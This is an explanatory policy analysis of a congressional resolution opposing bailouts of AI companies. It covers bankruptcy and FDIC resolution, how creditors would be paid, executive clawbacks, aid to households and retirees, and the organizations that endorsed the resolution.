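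Character Technologies, the AI company that runs the chatbot platform Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes court papers in which the company blamed high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. The company plans a court-supervised sale by the end of the year, according to dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026). Law360's *AI-Moderated Social App Hits Ch. 11 With $32M Debt* reports that WeAre8, a social media platform that uses AI to moderate content, has more than $32 million of debt and also plans to sell all its assets in Chapter 11.

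*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) generalizes from one company's heavy cash losses to the whole industry. Character.ai offers an entertainment chatbot and faces lawsuits over harm to teenagers, so its losses are weak evidence about companies that sell AI to businesses. The case does show that a small AI company can enter bankruptcy without upsetting the financial system.

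In his Open Markets Institute report, Matthew Scherer argues that Chapter 11 would also be enough for a technology company that is solvent but short of cash. Unlike a large bank, such a company could spend months in court without freezing other people's deposits. A long case would still be costly, though. Scherer notes that AI chips last less than a decade and quickly lose value as better ones arrive, so creditors' main asset could be worth less by the end of the negotiations.

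Selling early can also be costly. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX owned about 8 percent of Anthropic when it went bankrupt in 2022, and its new managers sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Two years later, when Scherer put Anthropic's value at $380 billion, the same shares would have been worth many times as much.

### Resolution for banks and other financial firms

A bank can't use the Bankruptcy Code. When its regulator closes it, the FDIC becomes the receiver, taking control of the bank and settling its debts. The FDIC usually tries to sell the deposits and many of the assets to another bank over a weekend, so customers can use their accounts on Monday. It must choose the method that costs the deposit insurance fund least, unless officials invoke the exception for threats to the financial system. Depositors are paid before bondholders and other unsecured creditors. A bank's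 parent company still goes through ordinary bankruptcy, as Silicon Valley Bank's did in March 2023.

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act created a similar procedure for large financial companies that are not banks. The Federal Reserve's board and the FDIC's board normally recommend its use, each by a two-thirds vote. The Treasury secretary must then find, after consulting the president, that the company is failing, that an ordinary bankruptcy would seriously threaten financial stability, and that no private alternative would prevent the failure. If the company objects, a federal court has 24 hours to rule. The FDIC then removes the managers responsible and winds the company down. It can move the useful parts into a temporary company while it looks for buyers.

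No administration has used Title II. It might apply to a large private credit firm, but an AI developer would not qualify, because a company must get at least 85 percent of its revenue from financial activities or belong to another listed category, such as bank holding companies.

The sponsors ask that insolvent financial firms go through "orderly resolution processes, as laid out in statute". But the statute treats Title II as a last resort and leaves most financial companies that are not banks to ordinary bankruptcy. If the sponsors want Title II to be the normal procedure, Congress would have to change the law.

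Title II also involves public money, because the Treasury can lend to the receivership so that the FDIC can keep essential operations running during the wind-down. The FDIC must repay the loan from asset sales and, if those fall short, from charges on creditors who received extra payments and on other large financial companies. The House resolution's first clause opposes assistance that prevents an orderly resolution, so it seems to permit a loan that helps carry one out. The distinction is sensible, but the sponsors would have to defend a large federal loan to a failed Wall Street firm in the middle of a crisis.

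Life insurers have a separate system run by the states. *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) raises the concern that private equity firms unload bad loans on insurers they own, while state guaranty funds would pay the policyholders if those insurers failed. The funds collect money from other insurers after a failure, and in most states those insurers can deduct some of the cost from their taxes. Taxpayers could therefore bear part of an AI loss without any of the federal measures that the resolution opposes. Coverage is capped, often at $250,000 for an annuity, so retirees with larger policies could still lose money.

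### How creditors would divide the money

Suppose an AI developer fails and its assets sell for $30 billion. It owes $20 billion on loans secured by its chips, which the lenders can take if it does not pay. Another $2 billion covers bankruptcy costs and the wages that the law puts ahead of ordinary debts. Its suppliers have $80 billion of unsecured claims, mostly from computing contracts it broke.

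If the chips sell for at least $20 billion, the secured lenders get all their money. The next $2 billion goes to costs and wages, which leaves $8 billion for $80 billion of unsecured claims, or 10 cents on the dollar. Shareholders get nothing because the creditors have not been paid in full.

| Group | Claims | Payment | Paid per dollar of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders secured on chips | $20 billion | $20 billion | $1.00 |
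| Bankruptcy costs and priority wages | $2 billion | $2 billion | $1.00 |
| Unsecured creditors | $80 billion | $8 billion | $0.10 |
| Shareholders | Whatever remains | Nothing | Nothing |

The result depends on how much of the $30 billion comes from the chips. If the chips bring in only $14 billion and the other assets $16 billion, the secured lenders are $6 billion short and must claim that amount alongside the unsecured creditors. After costs and wages, $14 billion remains for $86 billion of claims, or about 16 cents on the dollar. The suppliers do better, and the secured lenders recover about 75 cents.

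The suppliers' claims might also be smaller than they look. A cloud company that gets its computing capacity back must generally subtract from its claim what it can earn by reselling it. If resale cut the claims in half, the same $8 billion would pay 20 cents on the dollar. But a crash severe enough to ruin a large developer would probably leave few customers wanting that much computing.

The law partly protects workers by giving priority to wages earned in the 180 days before the filing, up to $17,150 per person. An engineer owed $40,000 from that period would receive the first $17,150 in full and 10 cents on the dollar for the rest, or $19,435 in total. Customers and people with injury claims usually have no priority. Character.AI faces lawsuits from families who say their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots, according to CBS News' *Character.ai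 files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Unless insurance covers their claims, those families would generally rank alongside the company's unsecured suppliers. If the sponsors want bankruptcy to support "workers and consumers" much more than it does now, Congress would have to raise the wage limit or create a new priority.

### Pension and retirement savers

Under the draft, bankruptcy and resolution should prioritize "pension and retirement fund holders". But bankruptcy law ranks claims by type and rarely by who owns them. In the example, a pension fund would recover everything it had invested in the secured loan, 10 cents on the dollar for unsecured bonds, and nothing for shares. Retirement savers often own shares through index funds, so many of the people the sponsors want to prioritize would rank last.

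A bankruptcy judge could not move pension funds and retirement savers ahead of other claimants. Congress would have to amend the Bankruptcy Code, and the change would take money from other creditors. Suppose a failed company had $8 billion to pay $80 billion in unsecured claims, or 10 cents on the dollar. If pension funds held $5 billion of those claims and the law required paying them in full, the remaining $3 billion would pay the other creditors only 4 cents on the dollar. Protecting shareholders would cost much more. If retirement savers had paid $20 billion for their shares, the whole $8 billion would cover only 40 percent of their loss, and suppliers and bondholders would get nothing.

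Such a rule would also be hard to apply. An index fund may hold shares for both a retired teacher and a millionaire, so the court would have to identify the fund's individual savers. Lenders would charge more if shareholders might be paid before them. The Constitution also limits how much Congress could take from secured lenders. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down a law that took too much from mortgage lenders to help bankrupt farmers.

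The government favored retirees in another way in Chrysler's 2009 bankruptcy. It financed a new company that bought most of the carmaker's assets, and a trust for retired workers' health care received more than half of the new company's shares. Chrysler's secured lenders got 29 cents on the dollar. Indiana pension funds for teachers and police officers were among those lenders and asked the Supreme Court to stop the sale, but the Court let it proceed. The arrangement helped Chrysler's retirees but left the Indiana pension funds with a loss, and it depended on the sort of federal rescue that Casar and Waters oppose.

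The failed company's employees are in a better position than outside investors. Their retirement accounts are normally held in a separate trust that creditors can't claim, although any employer shares in those accounts could become worthless. A federal agency insures traditional company pensions up to a limit, but few technology companies offer them.

The demand makes more sense as a plan to protect retirees outside the bankruptcy, which the sponsors call for separately in the resolution. Taxpayers would then bear the cost instead of other creditors. If the sponsors want to change the order of payment, they should say which creditors would receive less.

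### Who would buy the assets

The sponsors also don't want these proceedings to "further the concentration of market power in the technology or financial sectors". But in a crash, few buyers would have $30 billion to spend. The most likely buyers would be the largest technology companies, which have other income and could use the chips, models and data centers immediately.

Scherer expects the three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to try to buy weaker rivals such as Oracle and the newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. He thinks they would ask judges and regulators to overlook the harm to competition, and he considers such leniency a covert bailout. He would instead turn cloud computing into a public utility and separate its ownership from AI, which goes further than the resolution does.

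Large companies have bought the assets of bankrupt technology firms before. In 2011, a group that included Apple and Microsoft outbid Google for about 6,000 patents from Nortel, a bankrupt telecommunications company, and paid $4.5 billion. The Justice Department investigated but allowed the deal after Apple and Microsoft made promises about how they would license the patents. Large banks can also grow by buying failed ones. In 2023, the FDIC sold most of First Republic Bank to JPMorgan Chase, already the country's largest bank. Federal law normally bars a bank with so many of the nation's deposits from buying another, but it makes an exception for failing banks.

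A bankruptcy judge's approval of a sale doesn't exempt the buyer from antitrust law. If the sale is worth more than roughly $130 million, the buyer usually has to notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission and wait 15 days, half the normal period. The agencies can extend the wait by asking for more information. They can then sue to block the purchase, or allow it on the condition that the buyer sells some of the assets.

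A buyer can reply that the failing company would have disappeared anyway. The agencies accept this defense only if the company cannot pay its debts, could not reorganize under Chapter 11, and has looked in good faith for a buyer that would do less harm to competition. They treat any offer above the assets' liquidation value as a reasonable alternative, even if a dominant company has offered much more. As written, these rules are close to what the sponsors want.

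The sponsors want both bankruptcy and competition, but these aims can conflict because bankruptcy is supposed to get as much money as possible for creditors. Suppose a technology giant bids $30 billion for the developer and a group of smaller companies bids $24 billion. After secured lenders, costs and wages are paid, the lower bid leaves $2 billion for unsecured creditors, or 2.5 cents on the dollar instead of 10. A pension fund that held the developer's unsecured bonds would recover three-quarters less if the lower bid were accepted to protect competition.

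For an AI developer, though, many of the unsecured creditors could be technology giants, since they supply the computing. If they held $70 billion of the $80 billion in claims, they would bear $5.25 billion of the $6 billion lost by accepting the lower bid, which would make that bid easier to defend. Holding such large claims would also give them strong influence over the bankruptcy, and they could gain control of the developer without bidding if it reorganized and gave its creditors shares. The agencies could challenge that too, but they would have to watch for it.

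Financial investors can provide some competition for the assets. The largest buyer of FTX's Anthropic shares was a company linked to the government of Abu Dhabi, and trading and investment firms bought others. This precedent is only mildly encouraging, because buying a minority stake in a growing company is much easier than taking over a bankrupt one with enormous computing bills. A court could also approve licensing a model to several buyers, since software can be copied at little cost. The buyers would probably pay less in total than one buyer would for exclusive rights.

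Antitrust review may also come too late. Google hired away Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology before the company failed. McKim (2026), in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, treats this as an unusual kind of acquisition. Hiring people and buying a nonexclusive license generally don't trigger the advance notice that a merger does. By the time a company like this reaches bankruptcy court, its most valuable people may already work for a larger competitor.

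### What executives would have to return

The third part of clause 2 covers senior executives "found to have taken excessive risks, violated fiduciary duties, or acted unlawfully". Such executives should face civil and criminal law, pay penalties and return their "ill-gotten gains together with everything those gains purchased". The draft's list of purchases includes:

- mansions and vacation homes
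- private aircraft, yachts and luxury vehicles
- survival bunkers
- art and collectibles

Manríquez reports that the introduced text also lists golden parachutes (large payments to departing executives) and unvested equity (shares they have not yet earned). The shares would be worthless if the company were insolvent. Bankruptcy law already limits executives' severance pay during a case, and a trustee can sometimes recover excessive payments made in the two years before it.

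The list is mostly for effect, because courts can already order people convicted of fraud to forfeit the proceeds and any property bought with them, including houses and yachts. Read literally, the list would also count some money twice. An executive who gained $50 million through fraud and spent $20 million of it on a yacht would have to give up both the $50 million and the yacht, a total of $70 million before any penalty. The sponsors more likely mean that the money should be recoverable even after it has been spent.

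The word "or" matters more, because it would make excessive risk enough on its own. Unlawful conduct includes lying to investors about revenue or hiding a debt that the company had to disclose. As Luckey notes, prosecutors would need evidence that an executive broke a specific law. Fiduciary duties are an executive's obligations to act with care and put the company's interests first. Breaking them is usually a civil matter, and the remedy is damages.

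Taking a large risk is neither a crime nor automatically a breach of duty. If a chief executive tells investors that the company will borrow $50 billion for data centers, the board approves the plan after a proper study, and the company then loses all the money, the executive has probably done nothing unlawful. Courts in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, generally don't second-guess a decision that managers made honestly and with adequate information. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should pay for failing to see the danger in subprime mortgages, but it let shareholders pursue a claim over the departing chief executive's pay package, worth about $68 million.

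Investors also have less power than they did to challenge managers in court. Americans for Financial Reform's *Oligarchs Take Over Corporations Fact Sheet* (2026) criticizes Delaware, Texas and Nevada for changing their laws in ways that strengthen corporate insiders. Bankruptcy partly offsets this, because a trustee can pursue the company's claims against its former managers on behalf of creditors.

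Casar's public explanation was narrower than his resolution. In the Congressional Progressive Caucus release, he said that "executives who commit fraud should be held accountable", which existing law already provides for. To punish excessive risk as such, Congress would have to define it, and the Constitution would prevent any new crime from covering earlier conduct. After the financial crisis, Britain made it a crime for a senior banker to make a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail. The offense requires conduct far below what anyone could reasonably expect of someone in that position, and prosecutors have apparently never used it.

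### Existing clawback laws

A clawback recovers pay or profits that an executive has already received. Federal law has three main versions:

| Law | When it applies | Who can lose pay | What they can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 304 (2002) | A public company corrects its accounts because of misconduct | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Bonuses, share awards and profits from share sales in the 12 months after the false accounts appeared |
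| Dodd-Frank Act, section 954 (2010) | A listed company corrects a significant accounting error | Current and former executive officers | Excess performance pay from the previous three years |
| Dodd-Frank Act, Title II (2010) | The FDIC winds down a large financial company | Executives and directors substantially responsible for the failure | Up to two years of pay, with no time limit for fraud |

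Suppose the chief executive of a listed AI company receives a $20 million bonus based on revenue and makes a $200 million profit from selling shares in the year after the company publishes its accounts. The company then collapses. If the accounts were accurate, nothing can be recovered under either of the first two laws. If they contained an innocent error and the bonus should have been $8 million, the company must recover the extra $12 million under section 954. If misconduct caused the error, the Securities and Exchange Commission can seek the whole $220 million under Sarbanes-Oxley, even if the chief executive took no part in it.

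Neither law therefore covers an executive who reported a reckless investment accurately and sold shares before it failed. Both also exempt companies that have not sold shares to the public, including some of the most valuable AI developers.

Title II is much closer to what the sponsors want because it doesn't depend on false accounts. The FDIC can recover pay from executives who failed to manage the company with ordinary care. Title II also puts any pay still owed to senior executives behind the claims of ordinary creditors. But it applies only to financial companies in the special procedure, so the FDIC couldn't use it against the head of an AI developer.

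It didn't apply to executives of the banks that failed in 2023 either, because banks have their own receivership process. Greg Becker, Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, had sold about $3.6 million of shares less than two weeks before the bank closed. Senators from both parties responded with clawback bills. In June 2023, the Senate Banking Committee voted 21 to 2 for one that would have let the FDIC recover two years of pay from executives responsible for a bank's failure. The full Senate never voted on it, and it died when that Congress ended in January 2025. Waters sponsored a House bill on the same subject, which did not become law.

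The FDIC turned to an older power in January 2025, when it sued 17 former executives and directors of Silicon Valley Bank, alleging that they had mismanaged the bank's investments through gross negligence and breaches of duty. Such a suit can punish recklessness without proof of fraud, but the FDIC has to win damages in court, which is slower and less certain than taking back pay from a fixed period.

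The 2023 bill would be a good starting point for a law covering AI executives, because it tied repayment to responsibility for a failure and limited how far back the government could reclaim pay. Extending it beyond banking would be harder to justify. Banks accept close supervision in return for deposit insurance and access to emergency loans, while an AI company that goes bankrupt without federal help has mostly lost its investors' money. A clawback would be much easier to justify if the company had first taken a federal guarantee.

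## Help for workers, retirees and households

Instead of a bailout, Casar and Waters want the government to fund jobs, state and local services, unemployment insurance, food and housing aid, and protection for retirement savers, with automatic stabilizers to speed the help. The Congressional Progressive Caucus adds reforms to prevent later bubbles, and Manríquez reports that the introduced text also favors targeted aid for low-income households, people near retirement and underserved communities. Neither account mentions an amount, a source of money or a level of unemployment at which the aid would begin. Sponsors of a nonbinding resolution can omit these details, but members who disagree about whether to spend $50 billion or $1 trillion could then both vote for it.

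Casar's separate bill to tax AI companies would probably not supply the money. Serena Booth, a Brown University computer scientist quoted in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), says the tax "will raise little revenue" if AI doesn't replace millions of jobs. In a crash, AI companies would also earn less than investors had expected. The government would have to borrow, at least at first.

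### How a crash would reach households

Shares made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the dot-com peak in early 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). The Motley Fool cites an April 2026 Gallup survey in which 58 percent of adults owned stock, directly or through a fund or retirement account.

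A small minority of households owns most shares by value. The poorer half of households held 1.1 percent of shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026) shows that the richest 1 percent held $28.3 trillion, about half of the total, in the third quarter of 2025. These figures exclude shares in workplace retirement plans, which more households have. Middle-class families keep much of their wealth in their homes, so a fall in AI shares would directly cost them less than the housing crash did.

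Workers could lose their jobs when stock prices fall, because shareholders who feel poorer spend less. In a 2021 paper, the economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated that Americans reduce their yearly spending by 3.2 cents for each dollar of stock wealth they lose. If American households had borne all of the $2.7 trillion fall in Nvidia's market value in autumn 2026, they would spend about $86 billion less a year, or roughly a quarter of one percent of GDP. Foreign investors bore some of the loss, so the true effect is smaller.

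A crash on the scale of 2000 would be far more serious. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in October 2025 that it would cost American households more than $20 trillion and reduce GDP growth by about two percentage points. Under the 3.2-cent rule, a $20 trillion loss would reduce spending by $640 billion a year, or almost 2 percent of GDP, which is similar to her estimate.

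Small shareholders cut their spending more than large ones for each dollar they lose. In Swedish data, Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Kaveh Majlesi found that the poorer half of households changed their spending by 23 cents per dollar of unrealized gains, compared with about 3 cents for the richest 30 percent. But the poorer half of Americans own few shares. Their part of a $20 trillion loss would be around $220 billion, and at the Swedish rate they would spend only $50 billion less. Most of the lost spending would come from the rich, which would reduce the income of restaurant staff, builders and shop workers even if they owned no AI shares.

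Canceling construction would eliminate jobs more quickly. J.P. Morgan estimated in October 2025 that technology companies' spending on data centers and related equipment had added 1.1 percent to American GDP, Quartz reported. This contribution would disappear if spending merely stopped rising. If companies spend $500 billion two years in a row, they add nothing to growth in the second year. If they then cut spending to $300 billion, they subtract $200 billion from GDP, minus any fall in imports. Electricians and other construction workers would be among the first to lose work, since data centers employ many people during construction and few afterward.

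State governments would lose tax revenue as well. A Californian in the top bracket who sells shares at a $100 million profit owes the state about $13 million, and in a crash there may be no profit to tax. After the dot-com crash, California's revenue from capital gains and stock options fell by roughly two-thirds within two years. Nearly every state must balance its budget, so states draw on reserves, raise taxes or cut staff and services, which deepens the recession. As the House draft notes, state and local employment took more than ten years to recover after 2008, so the sponsors have good reason to include aid for state payrolls.

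### Automatic stabilizers

Some taxes and benefits already adjust automatically when people lose income. If a worker in the 22 percent federal tax bracket earns $20,000 less, her income tax falls by $4,400, so her after-tax income falls by $15,600. Food aid under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) rises as a family's income falls.

Unemployment insurance has a further stabilizer, called Extended Benefits. Most states pay regular benefits for up to 26 weeks. A state that has adopted the program's optional trigger adds 13 weeks when its average unemployment rate over three months reaches 6.5 percent and is at least 10 percent higher than in the same months of either of the two previous years. Suppose a state's rate rises from 4.8 to 6.6 percent in a year:

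1. The new rate is above 6.5 percent. It is also above 5.28 percent, which is 10 percent more than the year before, so the extension begins.
2. A worker who has used up 26 weeks of benefits at $450 a week can now receive another $5,850.
3. If 40,000 workers claim the full extension, they receive $234 million, most of which they are likely to spend on rent, food and other bills.
4. If unemployment reaches 8 percent, the extension grows to 20 weeks. It ends when unemployment falls back below 6.5 percent.

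The program has serious defects. Many states use a trigger that is harder to reach than this one. The extension can also end while unemployment is still high, because a state that stays at 7 percent for more than two years no longer has a rate 10 percent higher than in earlier years. States normally pay half the cost, $117 million in the example, just as their tax revenue is falling. Congress has therefore passed temporary extensions in every recent recession, but these have sometimes expired too soon. In 2020 it added $600 a week to unemployment benefits but let the supplement lapse at the end of July, when unemployment was still about 10 percent.

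The economist Josh Bivens writes in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending* that the United States lacks strong automatic stabilizers and that the Republican tax and spending law of 2025 weakened Medicaid and SNAP. Under that law, most states can cite a lack of jobs to suspend SNAP's work requirement only in areas where unemployment is above 10 percent. If a recession raised unemployment to 8 percent, many adults without young children could lose food aid after three months because they could not find work. From late 2027, states that make too many payment errors will also have to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits. Reversing these changes would be a practical first step for the sponsors.

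Congress could also make direct payments automatic. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending money to households when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. She suggested a first round worth 0.7 percent of GDP, which would be about $230 billion now. Her trigger would have identified past recessions early, but it also went off in the summer of 2024, when no recession followed. Congress would have to decide whether a faster response is worth the cost of occasional false alarms. I think it is for unemployment benefits, which go only to people without jobs, but I'm less sure about checks to everyone.

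Job creation is harder to automate. Asad Ramzanali, whose paper on an AI crash also opposes bailouts, told Casar's office that "the most direct policy response to mass unemployment is mass employment" and recommended designing a modern version of the Works Progress Administration, the New Deal agency that hired millions. Agencies need projects, supervisors and equipment before they can hire, so a program designed during the crash could easily start too late to help many of the workers it was meant for.

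### What the aid of 2009 and 2020 achieved

The 2009 stimulus law combined tax cuts, benefits, aid to states and public works at a cost of roughly $800 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it raised employment by 1.4 million to 3.6 million people in the third quarter of 2010. The range is wide because the office had to assume how much each kind of spending stimulates the economy. Critics such as the Stanford economist John Taylor argued that the grants to states did little to increase public purchases because states mostly used them to borrow less.

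Better evidence on state aid comes from comparing states that received different amounts for reasons unrelated to their recessions. Chodorow-Reich and three colleagues did this with the extra federal Medicaid money in the 2009 law and found that each $100,000 created 3.8 job-years (one job lasting one year), at a cost of about $26,000 per job-year.

Federal aid to state and local governments during the pandemic was much less effective. Jeffrey Clemens, Philip Hoxie and Stan Veuger estimated that it cost $855,000 for each state or local government job-year preserved through September 2021. Their figure counts only government jobs, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier one, but they also found little effect on the wider economy. The aid did less partly because many states' tax revenue recovered quickly along with share prices, so they needed the money less. In an AI crash, Congress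 could avoid this waste by linking aid to each state's unemployment or loss of revenue.

Aid to individuals had a clearer effect in 2020. The Census Bureau's supplemental poverty measure, which counts taxes and most government benefits, fell from 11.8 percent in 2019 to 9.1 percent in 2020, even though millions of people lost their jobs. The bureau calculated that stimulus payments alone lifted 11.7 million people out of poverty. The $600 supplement made unemployment benefits larger than previous pay for about three-quarters of eligible workers, according to the economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra. They and their coauthors later found that the supplement raised spending considerably and slowed the return to work only a little. Many workplaces were closed at the time, however, so equally generous benefits might discourage work more in an ordinary recession.

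The sponsors' best evidence for helping workers directly comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to small businesses and forgave most of the loans. David Autor and colleagues estimated that only 23 to 34 percent of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Most of the rest went to business owners and shareholders.

### Whether the aid would cause inflation

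In March 2021 Congress approved another $1.9 trillion of aid, and by June 2022 inflation had reached 9.1 percent. Economists still disagree about how much of this the aid caused. In 2022, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco compared the United States with other rich countries and estimated that fiscal support throughout the pandemic may have added about three percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. Other researchers there had predicted that the 2021 law would add only about 0.3 points a year. In 2023 the economists Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard attributed most of the early surge to energy and food prices and to shortages of goods.

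The lower estimate predates most of the inflation and relied on past relationships between jobs and prices that did not hold in 2021. The higher one covers more aid and cannot fully separate its effect from other differences between countries. The aid probably added significantly to inflation, because Congress sent it when the economy was already recovering and factories and ports could not keep up with demand.

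An AI crash would be different because people would spend less while the country could still produce as much as before. Aid that only replaced the lost spending would put little pressure on prices. Automatic triggers would also have reduced some of the 2021 aid as unemployment fell. But borrowing has become more expensive. At October's ten-year Treasury yield of about 5.3 percent, a $500 billion program would cost about $26.5 billion a year in interest.

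### Pensions and 401(k) accounts

AI companies' weight in index funds exposes many retirement savers to a crash, even if they never chose to buy AI shares. In November 2025, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate the danger. A bursting bubble could devastate the retirement accounts of working families and seniors, according to his office's *Congressman Subramanyam Calls For Investigation* (2025). The AI Now Institute's *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse* also lists pension funds and life insurance policies among the savings at risk. How much a retiree would lose depends on the kind of plan.

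| Source of retirement income | Who bears a fall in share prices | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional company pension | The employer, which must make up shortfalls | Federal insurance up to a limit if the plan fails |
| State or local government pension | Mainly taxpayers, sometimes workers and retirees | State law, no federal insurance |
| 401(k) or individual retirement account | The saver | None against market losses |
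| Social Security | Nobody directly, because the program owns no shares | Benefits set by law |

A traditional pension pays a fixed monthly amount. If the employer can't pay it, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), a federal agency, takes over the plan. For a single company's plan that failed in 2025, the PBGC guaranteed up to about $89,000 a year to someone who retired at 65. For plans that several employers share, the limit is $12,870 a year after 30 years of work. Employers pay for the insurance through premiums, but Congress also gave many shared plans taxpayer money in 2021.

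In a 401(k) account, a worker invests part of her pay and keeps whatever the investments are worth. Suppose a 64-year-old has $300,000, with 70 percent of it in shares. If shares fall by 40 percent, she loses $84,000 and may have to sell some of her remaining shares at low prices to cover her living expenses. A 35-year-old with $50,000 in the same mix loses $14,000, but has 30 years to recover and can buy more shares cheaply. The sponsors therefore have a good reason to single out people near retirement.

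### The problem with making savers whole

The sponsors do not explain what "protection" of retirement savers means, or whether it includes repaying market losses. Americans have roughly $14 trillion in 401(k)s and similar workplace accounts. If 60 percent of that is in shares and shares fall by 40 percent, repaying the losses would cost about $3.4 trillion, almost five times what Congress authorized for TARP in 2008.

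Much of the money would go to wealthy households that have little need for it. Households between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of wealth own 10.6 percent of these savings, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* (2026), and would receive about $360 billion. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements* (2026) shows that the same group has only 5.0 percent of traditional pension rights, so insuring those pensions favors the rich less.

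A promise to repay losses would also encourage people to gamble. Suppose a saver can put $100,000 into AI shares that are equally likely to gain or lose $60,000, for an average gain of zero. If the government promises to cover any loss beyond $20,000, she either gains $60,000 or loses $20,000, an average gain of $20,000 at public expense. Millions of savers would have the same reason to buy, and their purchases would raise the price of AI shares. Founders could then sell shares at the higher price, and AI companies could raise money more cheaply. The promise would therefore give the industry the kind of support that the resolution's sponsors want Congress to refuse.

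Compensation that nobody expected would not encourage risky investing before the crash, but savers would count on it next time. If the government paid $3.4 trillion into retirement accounts, many savers would put the money back into index funds, which would also raise the share prices of the surviving AI companies.

Congress has better ways to help retirees. Older savers normally have to withdraw a minimum amount from their retirement accounts each year. Congress suspended that rule for 2009 and 2020 so that savers would not have to sell when prices were low. In 2009 it also sent most Social Security recipients $250. A payment of $1,000 to each of about 70 million recipients would cost $70 billion, around 2 percent of the cost of repaying the 401(k) losses. It would help retirees who own no shares and would not encourage anyone to buy AI stock. Neither measure would do much for a 60-year-old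 who lost both her job and her savings, so she would depend more on unemployment benefits.

### Reforms to prevent the next bubble

Luckey reports that Casar and Waters want more disclosure of the AI industry's debts, the financing of data centers and the deals between technology companies and their lenders. The caucus describes the reforms as "far-reaching" but gives few details. Ramzanali's proposals are more specific. The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* reports that he wants Congress to restrict the subsidies states use to compete for data centers, and wants the Justice Department to enforce existing laws against accounting fraud.

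Disclosure alone would probably not prevent a bubble. Investors could read the dot-com companies' published accounts in 1999 and bought the shares anyway. Nvidia's guarantees for its customers are already public too. But private credit funds and joint ventures like Meta's in Louisiana make it hard to tell who would bear a data center's losses. If regulators required banks, insurers and large funds to report their AI loans in a common format, officials could see before a crash where losses might spread. During a run, they could also judge more quickly whether a bank was insolvent or only short of cash.

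## Supporters, critics and the free-market argument

Thirteen organizations endorsed the resolution on the day Casar and Waters introduced it, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Most of them are left-leaning. The next day a conservative columnist urged Republicans to oppose bailouts too, for reasons largely unrelated to the 2008 financial crisis.

### The endorsing organizations

| Type | Organizations |
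|---|---|
| Labor | American Federation of Teachers, Jobs With Justice |
| Consumer finance | Americans for Financial Reform, Center for Responsible Lending |
| Antitrust | American Economic Liberties Project |
| Investors | Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, Investor Alliance for Human Rights |
| AI policy | Future of Life Institute, Guardrails Action |
| Retirement benefits | Social Security Works |
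| Progressive campaigning | Demand Progress Action, Indivisible, P Street |

Some of these groups have a direct interest in the outcome. Many members of the American Federation of Teachers will depend on state pension funds, which own AI shares. Taxpayers would have to make up most of the funds' losses, and a state that puts more money into pensions has less for schools. The Center for Responsible Lending warned about an earlier bubble, predicting in December 2006 that 2.2 million subprime borrowers would lose their homes. Most of the mortgage industry still denied there was a problem. The two investor groups represent shareholders who press companies on social issues, so they are supporting a policy that could cost their own members money.

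Morgan Harper of the American Economic Liberties Project argues that Americans already pay for the AI buildout through higher power bills and a stock market that depends on a few companies, and "should not pay a second time with a bailout". Her point about power bills holds in some regions. Her stock market argument is weaker, because people with index funds have so far gained from those companies and would lose money only if the shares fell.

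Maya Jenkins of Americans for Financial Reform says the industry's financing puts working people's money at risk and compares it to the tactics that led to the 2008 crisis. She supports the whole package, including household aid and penalties for executives. Maya Handa, another supporter quoted in the release, praises the sponsors for keeping AI policy focused on the working class.

The economist Dean Baker, one of the few to warn of the housing bubble years before it burst, wants "any bailout from the collapse of the AI bubble" to benefit the whole country instead of the billionaires who caused the problem. His Center for Economic and Policy Research is not among the resolution's endorsers. If he means aid to households, he agrees with the sponsors. But his wording would also allow a rescue of companies on terms that favored the public, such as one that wiped out the shareholders and kept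 essential services running. Casar and Waters reject such a rescue when the company is insolvent. Baker's test is more flexible, and officials could abuse it more easily, since those who rescued the banks in 2008 also said they were doing it for the whole country.

### Why an AI risk group signed

The Future of Life Institute looks out of place on the list. The nonprofit works on extreme risks from new technologies and is widely known for asking AI developers, in a 2023 open letter, to pause their largest projects for six months.

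The most likely reason is that the institute had already taken a position on bailouts. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which dates from a meeting in New Orleans in January, lists 33 principles, including one under the heading "No Corporate Welfare" that AI corporations should not "be exempted from regulatory oversight or receive government bailouts". The resolution's title similarly rejects both money and exceptional regulatory support. The declaration also calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children, but it does not cover reckless borrowing.

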